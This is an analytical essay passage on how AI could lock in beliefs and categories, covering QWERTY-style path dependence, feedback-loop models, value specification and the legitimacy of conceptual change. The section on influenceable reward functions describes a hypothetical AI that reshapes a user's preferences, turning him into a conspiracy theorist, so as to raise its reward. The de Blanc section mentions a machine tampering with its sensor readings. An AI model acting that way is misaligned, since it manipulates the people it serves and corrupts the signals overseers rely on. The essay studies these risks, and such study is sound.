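Most of the changes researchers have measured so far look reversible. Podcasters began to avoid "delve" once it became a sign of ChatGPT, and people who presented themselves as analytical to an AI assessor did so less for a human one. The fourth link of the argument requires lock-in, which means that going back is very difficult or that nothing prompts people to do it. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how technologies become locked in, and computer scientists have recently built mathematical models of how this might happen with AI.

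### How an early lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it, and anyone who then switched sides alone would cause accidents. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it may not be the better one.

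The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this into a model with two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer. Buyers arrive in random order and each chooses once. The first type naturally prefers A, and gets a return of

a + r·n_A from choosing A, or b + r·n_B from choosing B

where a is greater than b, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and r is the value that each earlier choice adds. Such "increasing returns" can arise because engineers improve a technology as people use it, or because users need to match one another. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railways, which find a track gauge more valuable if more of the lines they connect to use it.

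A buyer of the first type will choose B over A if B's lead is greater than (a − b)/r, and the same rule applies in reverse to the second type. Suppose each type's natural preference is worth slightly less than ten earlier choices. At first the lead rises and falls at random, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Once either technology gets ten ahead, which takes a hundred choices on average, buyers of both types choose the leader. Its lead then grows with every sale, so the other technology never recovers.

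If r is negative, each choice makes a technology less attractive to later buyers. Buyers then switch to whichever technology is behind, and the market stays close to an even split. Both technologies can also survive if the returns stop increasing before either has a decisive lead.

If Arthur's model is a fair guide, people will find it harder to abandon AI's categories in codes, forms and software libraries than in prose or music. A set of diagnosis codes is more useful to a hospital if insurers and other hospitals use it too. But a style of cover letter helps an applicant less once everyone has adopted it, because it no longer makes the applicant stand out.

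The published version of Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may do little to change the outcome. A small grant for using different diagnosis codes would not help a hospital whose insurers still required the old ones.

### The typewriter keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when a typist struck neighbouring typebars in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to make jams rarer, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 of these machines, and rival designs that could not jam were already appearing. Some had a more sensible layout, whose main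 row had all the letters needed to spell over 70 per cent of English words.

Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. The economist Paul David identifies three conditions that locked it in. First, a typist's skill worked on only one layout, so typists and machines had to match. Second, every new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine more useful to employers, and every new machine gave the next typist a reason to learn QWERTY. Third, relearning was expensive. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, though, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

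The machines changed to suit habits that people had formed on an earlier machine. The same could happen with AI, because a company can replace a model more easily than millions of people can change how they work. If clerks have learned to set out their records under an early model's headings, the makers of later models have a commercial reason to support those headings even after the technical reason for them has gone, and users would see this as good service.

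Economists still dispute whether QWERTY did any harm. The US Navy retrained some typists on a layout that August Dvorak patented in 1932, and David repeated its claim that the gain in efficiency repaid the cost within ten days. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the Navy's test reportedly raised production by about 74 per cent, but the US government ran its own experiment in 1956 and kept QWERTY. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cite found Dvorak typists only 2 to 6 per cent ahead.

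The size of the gain determines whether anyone should switch. Suppose relearning takes a typist 100 hours. If she ends up 30 per cent faster, she will make up the lost time after about 430 hours of typing. If she ends up 5 per cent faster, she will need about 2,100 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work, and she may change jobs before then.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often constrain later ones. Sometimes this does no harm, and sometimes a choice turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. They count it as a market failure only if people knew of a better option, could feasibly have reached it, and did not take it. They think this is rare, because anyone who notices such an option has a reason to organise the switch and share in the gains. On their view, a bad standard survives only while switching would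 cost more than it is worth, and people are then right to keep it.

This reply is strong for keyboards, because anybody can time a typist on any layout. It is weaker for categories, because people may measure the gains using the categories themselves. A clinic that records its results under a model's list of illnesses can't easily find out what a different list would have shown.

The better option may also not exist yet. Arthur suggests that petrol cars owed their decisive lead over steam cars to one or two temporarily superior designs between 1896 and 1898. Manufacturers then put their efforts into petrol, and a NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine could have weighed about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. Arthur is cautious about such claims because hardly anyone had worked on improving steam in the decades between. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call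 this a market failure if nobody in 1898 could have known better. They may be right as economists, but drivers would still have been stuck with petrol.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Typists stayed with QWERTY because they needed to match the machines around them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes another route to lock-in, in which people and an AI repeat the same evidence to each other until new evidence has little effect.

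In the paper's model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, such as how often a drug causes a side effect. Each makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. Each forms a private belief from these measurements alone, and an aggregate belief that also takes into account what the others report. The people report their aggregate beliefs to the AI, and the AI reports its own back to them.

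A belief's precision measures how confident its holder is, and equals 1 divided by the belief's variance. λ₁ (lambda) is the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated precision in full, and a trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

The people's mistake is to treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it. Let p be the precision of a private belief, which grows steadily as measurements accumulate. Let A and H be the precision of the aggregate beliefs of the AI and of each person. In each round,

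A(t+1) = p(t+1) + (N−1)λ₁·H(t)

H(t+1) = p(t+1) + λ₂·A(t)

Putting the second equation into the first gives the AI's precision two rounds later:

A(t+2) = p(t+2) + (N−1)λ₁·p(t+1) + (N−1)λ₁λ₂·A(t)

The last term is the AI's own earlier confidence, which has come back to it by way of its users. The other terms come from measurements and grow only in proportion to time. So if

(N−1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the recycled confidence grows exponentially and new measurements soon count for almost nothing. The aggregate belief settles wherever the errors of the first few rounds happened to leave it, and everyone becomes more and more sure of it. If the product is 1 or less, the aggregate belief converges to the truth. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private belief, but the proof concerns the aggregate one. An average of someone's own measurements would approach the truth whatever anyone else believed.

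Qiu and colleagues tested this in simulations. Beliefs converged to the truth when the product was 0.9, but settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because with 100 people it is met when trust in each direction is only slightly above 0.1. But this assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence as if each of them had independent evidence. If it gave the whole crowd only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N−1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to place less trust in each member of a larger group. Lock-in therefore depends on both the number of users and whether developers treat a million similar ratings as a million separate pieces of evidence.

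### A simulated crowd and a year of chats

The team then replaced the numbers with opinions. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people with views on one of four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that saw the group's opinions and responded with its own. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views. Another model rated each view from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at the two ends. On all four questions the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held in eight runs.

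The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as having expertise, and they required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. The simulated people also had no new evidence to consider. The experiment shows that a group can converge when its members learn only from a summary of their own opinions, but it is poor evidence that real people would end up at an extreme.

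Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. If the feedback loop was at work, they expected the ideas in people's messages to become less diverse, especially after OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer data.

They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and software to arrange these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity was

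D = 1 − log(average of |T| / |T_uv|) / log|T|

Here |T| is the size of the whole tree, and |T_uv| is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, u and v. D is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, and 0 if all the concepts are the same. The main analysis covered only concepts about morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The evidence about new versions was more consistent. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a new version, although some other measures gave unclear results for one of those dates. When the most active 1 per cent of users were followed individually, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after new versions arrived, but only two of these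 results were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why diversity fell. Something else may have changed around the same dates. For example, a new version might be better at certain tasks, so people used it more for those. OpenAI may also not have trained on these conversations, so the researchers had to assume that the conversations resembled ChatGPT's use in general.

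Even a clear result would have been about beliefs and topics, not categories. The mathematical model assumes that everyone already agrees on what they are estimating. The WildChat study sorted every message into one fixed tree of topics, so it could show people concentrating on fewer topics, but not whether they had begun to divide topics up differently.

### When tastes move with the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry about categories more directly, because its model sorts everything an AI produces into kinds. In each round, the AI produces candidates and people select the ones they like. Developers train the next version on the selected candidates, while people's preferences move towards whatever the new version mostly produces.

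Developers may also mix in reference data, meaning data from a source that the AI has not influenced. The equation for how common each kind x becomes is

new share of x = (1 − η)·(share of x in the reference data) + η·(share of x among people's selections)

where η (eta) is the fraction of the training data that comes from people's selections. People are more likely to select a candidate whose features match their preferences, and τ (tau) sets how strongly the match affects their choice.

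Suppose that 60 per cent of an assistant's answers about grief treat it as an illness and the rest treat it as an ordinary part of life. Suppose also that the two kinds of answer have no features in common, τ is 1, and people choose from a very large number of candidates. People's preferences follow the assistant completely, so they also lean 60 to 40 towards illness. If developers use no reference data, each round multiplies the odds of an illness answer by e^(2s − 1), where s is the share of illness answers. The first round multiplies odds of 1.5 to 1 by e^0.2, or about 1.22, which gives 1.83 to 1, or a share of 65 per cent. People's preference for illness answers grows too, so the next increase is larger.

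| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people's selections | 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Half reference data, fixed at 60% illness | 60% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Half "reference" data that match the assistant's current mix | 60% | 62% | 65% | 68% | 72% | 76% | 100% |

Without reference data, the outcome depends entirely on the starting share. An assistant that began at 40 per cent illness would end at zero. When half of the data is reference data fixed at 60 per cent illness, the assistant ends at 67 per cent wherever it starts. Even from 10 per cent, the share rises to 32, 43 and 50 per cent in the first three rounds. The reference data stop one kind of answer from eliminating the other, but they do not bring the share back to 60 per cent.

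A little reference data may not be enough. If it makes up only a tenth of the training data, an assistant that starts at 60 per cent ends near 93 per cent, and one that starts at 40 per cent ends near 11 per cent. Collecting the reference data from people who have already adopted the assistant's mix slows the change but doesn't prevent it, as the last row of the table shows.

Wei and colleagues proved more generally that, without reference data, the system can come to rest only when people equally like everything the AI still produces. Any one kind of output can therefore take over completely, with people's preferences fixed on it. A kind that is already close to dominating, and that people already prefer, will drive out the others as long as none of them has exactly the same features. They also proved that, with enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts.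 A weak enough response from people has a similar effect in the retraining theorem of performative prediction.

The theorems guarantee less than the worked example might suggest. Under the example's assumptions, the theorem about dominance applies only once one kind makes up more than 87.5 per cent of answers. The theorem about a single end point applies only if reference data make up more than about 99.7 per cent of the training data, although in the example half is enough to produce a single end point. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so developers could not use them to work out how much reference data they need.

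The team also ran the loop with real image and text generators, using a formula in place of the people. The image generator made ten kinds of picture, and at first about 10 per cent showed aeroplanes. When the formula favoured aeroplanes, they made up more than 95 per cent of the output after 20 rounds. When it favoured cats, cats came to dominate. With 90 per cent reference data, all ten kinds stayed roughly equally common in both cases. GPT-2, an old language model, came to write mostly sports news when the formula favoured sport.

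In the main experiments, preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the AI's output in each round, so the results mostly show what happens when people keep selecting what they already like and provide little evidence about changing tastes. When the researchers let preferences move faster, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the generator's varied early output weakened the initial preference for them. So exposure to an AI can broaden people's preferences if it still produces a wide range of things.

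The model also fixes the kinds of answer in advance, as performative prediction does, so the people in it cannot think of a third kind of answer about grief.

### What works against lock-in

Companies replace their AI models often, but a replacement weakens the loop only if it learns from something other than what people selected from the old model, or if its makers decide to change its defaults. Each round in Wei and colleagues' model is a replacement, and it strengthens the old pattern because developers train the new version on those selections. Replacement helps if the new model has different habits from the old one, as OpenAI's later models do with "delve". Frequent changes also leave people less time to form habits around any one model, whereas the QWERTY layout stayed the same for generations of typists.

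Competition also helps only sometimes, because having more companies does not guarantee more variety. Users who dislike one company's categories can switch to another company if it offers different ones. But QWERTY won in a competitive market, and rival manufacturers adopted it because of competition. AI companies may also train their models on text that other companies' models wrote. Wei and colleagues cite work on several models that learn from recycled data, in which such connections could strengthen, weaken or even reverse the effect of people's selections.

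AI can also learn from sources other than people's opinions, such as mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check, or measurements of the weather. Qiu and colleagues say that abilities models acquire independently of humans, and people's own fact-checking, work against lock-in, but they leave open how strongly. In their equations, more accurate measurements would leave a locked-in belief closer to the truth, but only lower trust would prevent the lock-in. For that, users would have to realise that the AI's confidence came partly from them.

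Outside evidence of this kind is most useful for categories that make testable predictions. Doctors can check, for example, whether a model's new subtype of a disease helps predict which patients recover. Measurement can't settle whether grief is an illness or what counts as leadership potential, because the answers depend partly on what people want the categories for. For such questions, a developer who wants a source other than today's users would have to turn to older records or to people who have used AI less.

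Backlash is the way out of the loop with the best evidence, since it has already happened with "delve". This is an example of Arthur's diminishing returns, in which popularity drives people away. The backlash worked because people could recognise the word and replace it without anyone else's agreement. But a hospital that disliked a model's diagnosis codes would have to persuade its insurers to accept different ones before it could stop using them.

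## What would it do to telling AI what we value?

Suppose a town council tells an AI system to reduce loneliness among older residents. The instruction works only if the system's category of loneliness covers roughly the same people as the residents' own. If the system counts anyone with few visitors as lonely, it will send volunteers to a contented recluse and overlook a widow whose relatives visit often but never let her talk about her husband.

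Value specification means telling or teaching an AI system what to aim for and respect. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes two ways to align autonomous systems with our values. Developers could build machines capable of moral reasoning, but the paper describes this as unrealistic for now, and such machines might end up with different values from ours. Developers could instead write down values, and rules for ranking them, that are broad enough to guide a system in any situation. A written value such as "reduce harm" is also a category, so the second approach depends on people and machines sorting cases the same way.

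### Goals that depend on a picture of the world

A machine's goal can lose its meaning when the machine learns more about the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In one example, a machine that knows only classical physics has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects. It can't work out which situations to prefer until it translates its goal into the new terms.

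Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's own sensor readings, which don't depend on any theory. De Blanc rejects this because we care about the room, and the readings only stand in for it. A machine might also learn to tamper with the readings.

He proposes a translation instead. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one and U the function that scores each state in O₀. He looks for a map φ (phi) that matches each state in O₁ with its most likely counterparts in O₀, so that

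new score of a state = U(φ(state))

De Blanc chooses the map φ, and a second map in the other direction, so that each model can be used to predict the other's predictions as accurately as possible. In his test case, a machine's model of a corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five positions. The best map he found matched the new right-hand end with the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions, so the machine still goes to the right-hand end. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

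The corridor is an easy case because the machine can detect when it has reached an end. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many physical categories may be nearly as easy to translate. Loneliness is harder because nobody can tell from a list of visits where it begins.

Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* explains why human values are especially hard to translate. People mostly value things they infer and cannot directly observe, which statisticians call latent variables. A daughter wants her father to be happy in his care home, not just to look happy when she visits. Some things people value may not exist at all, as in Wentworth's example of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

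This makes values hard to learn by asking. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. They will reject worlds in which they see news pictures of mass graves, but they won't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Watching what people do also misses some of their values, since they care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

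An AI that uses people's model of the world will inherit its mistakes, but a more accurate model may contain nothing that matches what people value. Wentworth wanted a way to identify which parts of one model correspond to the concepts in another, but knew of no satisfactory method.

De Blanc and Wentworth both treat people's concepts as fixed while somebody works out the translation. If people's concepts move towards the machine's, the translation gets easier without anyone improving it. Once people have fully adopted the machine's categories, φ has nothing left to translate, and every test that compares the machine's judgements with theirs will show agreement. But people may no longer be asking for what they originally wanted.

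### A hypothetical care service

A hypothetical care service has 1,000 clients. Its software estimates whether each client is lonely from the number of visits and calls they receive, and once a year the service asks the clients themselves. In the first year, the software's estimates match the clients' answers in 70 per cent of cases. Of the other 300 clients, 200 have plenty of contact but say they are lonely, and 100 see almost nobody but say they are fine. Five years later, the estimates match the answers in 95 per cent of cases.

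The software may have learned, for example, that one long conversation matters more than five short calls. Or the clients' idea of loneliness may have changed. If staff tell a woman her contact score every month, she may start to think she can't be lonely in a week with nine calls. Or the clients who were hardest to classify may have left.

If the service kept its first-year clients' descriptions of their lives as well as their answers, it can find out by running today's software on those old cases and asking today's clients to judge them too.

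| What happened | Today's software agrees with first-year answers | Today's clients agree with first-year answers |
|---|---|---|
| The software learned | About 95% | Nearly always |
| The clients' idea moved | About 70% | 65% to 75% |
| Hard cases left the service | About 70% | Nearly always |

The range in the second row follows from the other figures. If today's clients agree with the software on 95 per cent of the old cases, and the software agrees with the first-year answers on 70 per cent, then the clients must agree with the first-year answers on between 65 and 75 per cent.

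Real results would probably have a mixture of causes. Judging a stranger's loneliness from a written account is also different from judging one's own. The accounts have to be in the clients' own words, because if the service kept only the number of contacts, the records would leave out why some clients with many visitors felt lonely.

Even a perfect recheck would not show which idea of loneliness is better. Perhaps many of the 200 clients with plenty of contact were depressed and called it loneliness because they had no better word. The newer idea would then separate two problems that need different kinds of help. Or perhaps they were right to call it loneliness, and the service no longer hears from people it is failing. The service could check whether they sleep badly or want to move closer to old friends, but someone would still have to decide how much those things matter.

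### When an AI can change what it is meant to satisfy

If the service rewards its software for agreeing with clients, the software can increase its reward by changing the clients' answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem that covers the preference shifts recommender systems can cause and other changes in what people want.

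They start from a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI tries to maximise its total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for how things change becomes

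T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

This is the probability of the next state of the world, s, and of the person, θ, given their current states and the AI's action, a. For the care service, s could be a client's week and θ could include her idea of loneliness. If that idea changed, the same week could get a different score.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would score being shown them at −100 before they influence him and +100 afterwards. If doing nothing scores zero, an AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them has a total of −100 after the first step, zero after the second and more than zero from the third, so it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The AI should never show him the theories according to his original preferences, but should always show them according to his later ones. The researchers call a case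 "normatively ambiguous" when no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, a child who hates piano lessons at first but comes to love them could produce the same scores as Bob.

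A developer has to choose whose judgement the AI should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight options and found a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
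| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI resists later changes of mind, and may make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgements the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how the person changes | Often the AI can do nothing useful |
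| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Some bad influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One judgement that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to have | Often the AI can do nothing useful |

Using the initial judgement isn't safe, even though the AI gains nothing by changing the person's mind. Carroll and colleagues show why with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he finds that he hates the life. Relearning Derek's preferences later might help him, but it would not help Bob, who would by then ask for more conspiracy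 theories.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It first rules out any policy π, meaning any plan for how the AI will act, that fails the condition

expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under R_θ, for every θ

From the remaining policies, it chooses one that can't be improved for one θ without making things worse for another. For Bob, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. The care service could do slightly more. It could add seven short calls to the long weekly visit if clients with either idea of loneliness would welcome the calls or at least not mind them, but it could not replace the visit with the calls, because clients with the older idea would object.

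Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these objectives without saying so. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time is close to using real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings is close to using final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something. Both comparisons depend on simplifications. The paper's examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

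### When a measure replaces a value

People can also adopt a measure as their own when no system gains from it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) uses the term for cases where someone with rich or still-forming values encounters an explicit, usually simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without adjustment. One of Nguyen's relatives went on a European holiday with a couple who had step counters. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal.

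Using a measure is not value capture if the person stays in charge of it. Someone might count steps for a few months, ask whether she feels healthier, and stop counting if she doesn't.

The type most relevant to AI is what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people describe their values as before but change how they apply them. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge her papers by how often others cite them. A client of the care service might still say that she doesn't want to be lonely, but decide whether she is lonely by counting her calls. Clients surveyed about how much loneliness mattered to them would give the same answers as before.

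Everyone gets values from others, and Nguyen does not object to that, but argues that people need to adjust those values to fit their own lives. For example, Nguyen was miserable trying to climb ever harder rock faces but happy trying to climb elegantly. An institution's measure has to be the same for everyone, so it discourages such adjustment. Nguyen accepts that adopting a standard measure can still be worthwhile, because it is easy to use and many people want the motivation it gives them.

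Warning people that a measure is crude may not stop them from pursuing it. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to rank countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments mostly ignored the report and worked hard to improve their rank, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

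Value capture is a good description of what a contact score might do, but it fits many of AI's other categories less well. It requires an explicit version of a value, and applicants who don't know that a hiring model prefers a certain style can't adopt that preference as their goal. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen calls the simplified version "typically quantified", so a chatbot's definitions could count as well as scores. But the best evidence for value capture comes from rankings and other metrics.

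### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's guidance for its models around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new section also covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

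OpenAI doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally, or one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should point out things the person may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision already made.

This is a sensible protection against paternalism. If a client asks for help with her loneliness, the model should not secretly decide that her real problem is something else. But if her idea of loneliness has moved towards the contact score, a model that faithfully follows her instructions will act on the new idea. She will probably say that the model understood her, and this will be true of what she now means by loneliness.

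Memory could make this better or worse. Recent conversations may be full of words the client picked up from the software. But a model that remembers older conversations could remind her of her old complaint that none of her visitors really knew her, and ask whether that still bothers her. This would fit OpenAI's guidance because she would still make the decision.

Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the company has set out its intentions for its Claude models and the reasons behind them. A reason may remain clear even if the meaning of a word changes. If the council explained that it wanted to reduce loneliness because some residents feel that nobody would notice if they died, a model could check whether the number of visits reflected that concern. The words in the explanation could change meaning too, but more than one would have to change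 to hide the original aim.

Examples can also help fix a meaning if they are difficult enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's guidance have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A miserable man with no visitors would count as lonely under different ideas of loneliness, so the widow with the busy relatives, who counts as lonely under only some of them, would make a better example.

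### The argument in five premises

The worry about value specification depends on five claims:

1. People tell AI systems what to aim for in words, and what the words mean depends on people's concepts.
2. Developers test whether a system has understood by comparing its judgements with people's current judgements.
3. Using the system can move people's concepts towards the system's categories.
4. When this happens, agreement rises even if the system has come no closer to the original aim.
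5. The original concept picked out something worth caring about that the new one misses.

If the first four are true, rising agreement is weak evidence that a system is doing what people originally wanted. If the fifth is also true, people may lose something valuable while the test results look better than before.

Developers state aims in words and test systems against people's judgements. For some aims, they can also check results against outside measurements, such as a hospital's count of deaths. The argument is therefore strongest for aims such as protecting dignity, ensuring fairness and reducing loneliness, where people's judgements are most of the evidence.

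The claim that using AI moves people's concepts has the least support, because the evidence so far mostly shows changes in words and self-presentation. If concepts do move, agreement will rise for the reason the argument gives, although developers can detect this if they keep old judgements. Whether the original concept was worth keeping is a question about values, and the answer may vary by concept.

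### Moral progress also changes concepts

A critic could accept the first four premises and ask why people's original aims deserve protection. Concepts have always changed, and moral progress has often depended on it. People have gained words, for example, for wrongs they previously couldn't name. If a machine had learned what health means from the doctors who medicalised homosexuality, and had kept their definition, it would have gone on looking for a cure for homosexuality. A care service that kept its first-year idea of loneliness forever could make the same kind of mistake.

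This objection defeats any rule that treats all conceptual change as a loss. It does not show that the changes AI causes are improvements, so we still need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Nora Ammann on what makes a change in values legitimate, but consider the question unsettled. We can draw some tests from their eight objectives, and other philosophers and developers suggest more.

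One test is whether people approve of the change afterwards. This respects their current views, but Bob approves of having become a conspiracy theorist. Clients who have come to judge loneliness by the number of calls will also approve, because the service is doing well by that standard.

Asking for approval beforehand would have protected Bob, but it would also have blocked much moral progress, since most of those nineteenth-century doctors would have rejected today's view of homosexuality. People often can't assess a concept fairly until they have lived with it. Requiring approval both before and after, as ParetoUD in effect does, blocks the same progress.

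We could instead ask whether the change would have happened without AI. Researchers could only estimate that, as with any other baseline. We would also have to assume that people's concepts would have developed well without AI. A good AI tutor changes how a student thinks about physics, and that change isn't bad just because it wouldn't have happened without the tutor.

A more promising test is whether people knew about the change, heard reasons for and against it, and could refuse it or adapt it to their own lives. The campaign to stop treating homosexuality as an illness passes, because people argued about it openly for decades. The change in word choice in Yakura and colleagues' experiment would fail, because hardly any of the people who picked up the chatbot's synonyms noticed its odd vocabulary. But children learn most of their concepts without noticing or weighing reasons, and we don't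 usually think this makes those concepts illegitimate. People also can't adapt every category to themselves. A patient, for example, can't choose her own diagnosis codes.

Finally, we could ask which concept serves people's purposes better. This works for purposes that don't depend on the concept in dispute, such as recovering from an illness. Richardson (2024), in *Value Magnetism*, criticises the general view that our own values determine which concepts we ought to use, because factors partly independent of our values settle some disputes about concepts. AI's influence adds another difficulty, because if using the software has changed what clients want as well as what they mean by "lonely", their purposes may favour the new concept only because the software shaped both. Richardson argues that choosing concepts well requires objective values, but even if these exist, a developer would still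 need a way to identify them.

None of these tests is enough alone, but they fail in different cases, so it is better to use several. A change that people first opposed, then argued about openly and later accepted is much less worrying than one they never noticed and approve of only now. The care service could show clients how their answers have changed since the first year and ask which idea of loneliness it should use. Some might still choose the number of calls, and their choice would be a better reason to use that measure than the 95 per cent agreement.

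## Could people still notice the change and reverse it?

Clients of the care service could compare two ideas of loneliness only because the service had kept a record of the older one. Most organisations keep no such record. To correct a category, people need a signal that something is wrong, words to describe the problem, and the means to fix it. They could lose any one of these and still have the others.

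Evidence of harm can fade while the harm continues. For example, clients who find the service useless may leave, and then nobody hears their complaints. The data from a stable model give no reason to change it, a state Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken to an echo chamber. Slow damage is also hard to see, as German foresters found with their spruces. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, add that the influence of printing was partly visible in the historical record, whereas people mostly consult chatbots in private. They are most concerned about "delegation", meaning the adoption of an AI's recommendation or framing in an important decision with little checking. They accept that nobody has yet shown it to be widespread.

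### A harm without a name

Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, recounts the best-known case of missing words, that of Carmita Wood. In 1971 Wood became the first woman to work as an administrative assistant in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University. A distinguished professor at the laboratory repeatedly touched her and made sexual gestures in front of her. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned.

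When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left, and she could say only that her reasons were personal. The office rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, who belonged to a feminist discussion group. Every member of the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for the behaviour to advertise it, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

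The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses what happened at the benefits office as her main example of hermeneutical injustice. Someone suffers this injustice when she can't make sense of an important social experience or explain it to others, and a significant cause is that some group has had too little part in shaping how society interprets such experiences. Fricker would call the same difficulty bad luck if it didn't have that cause.

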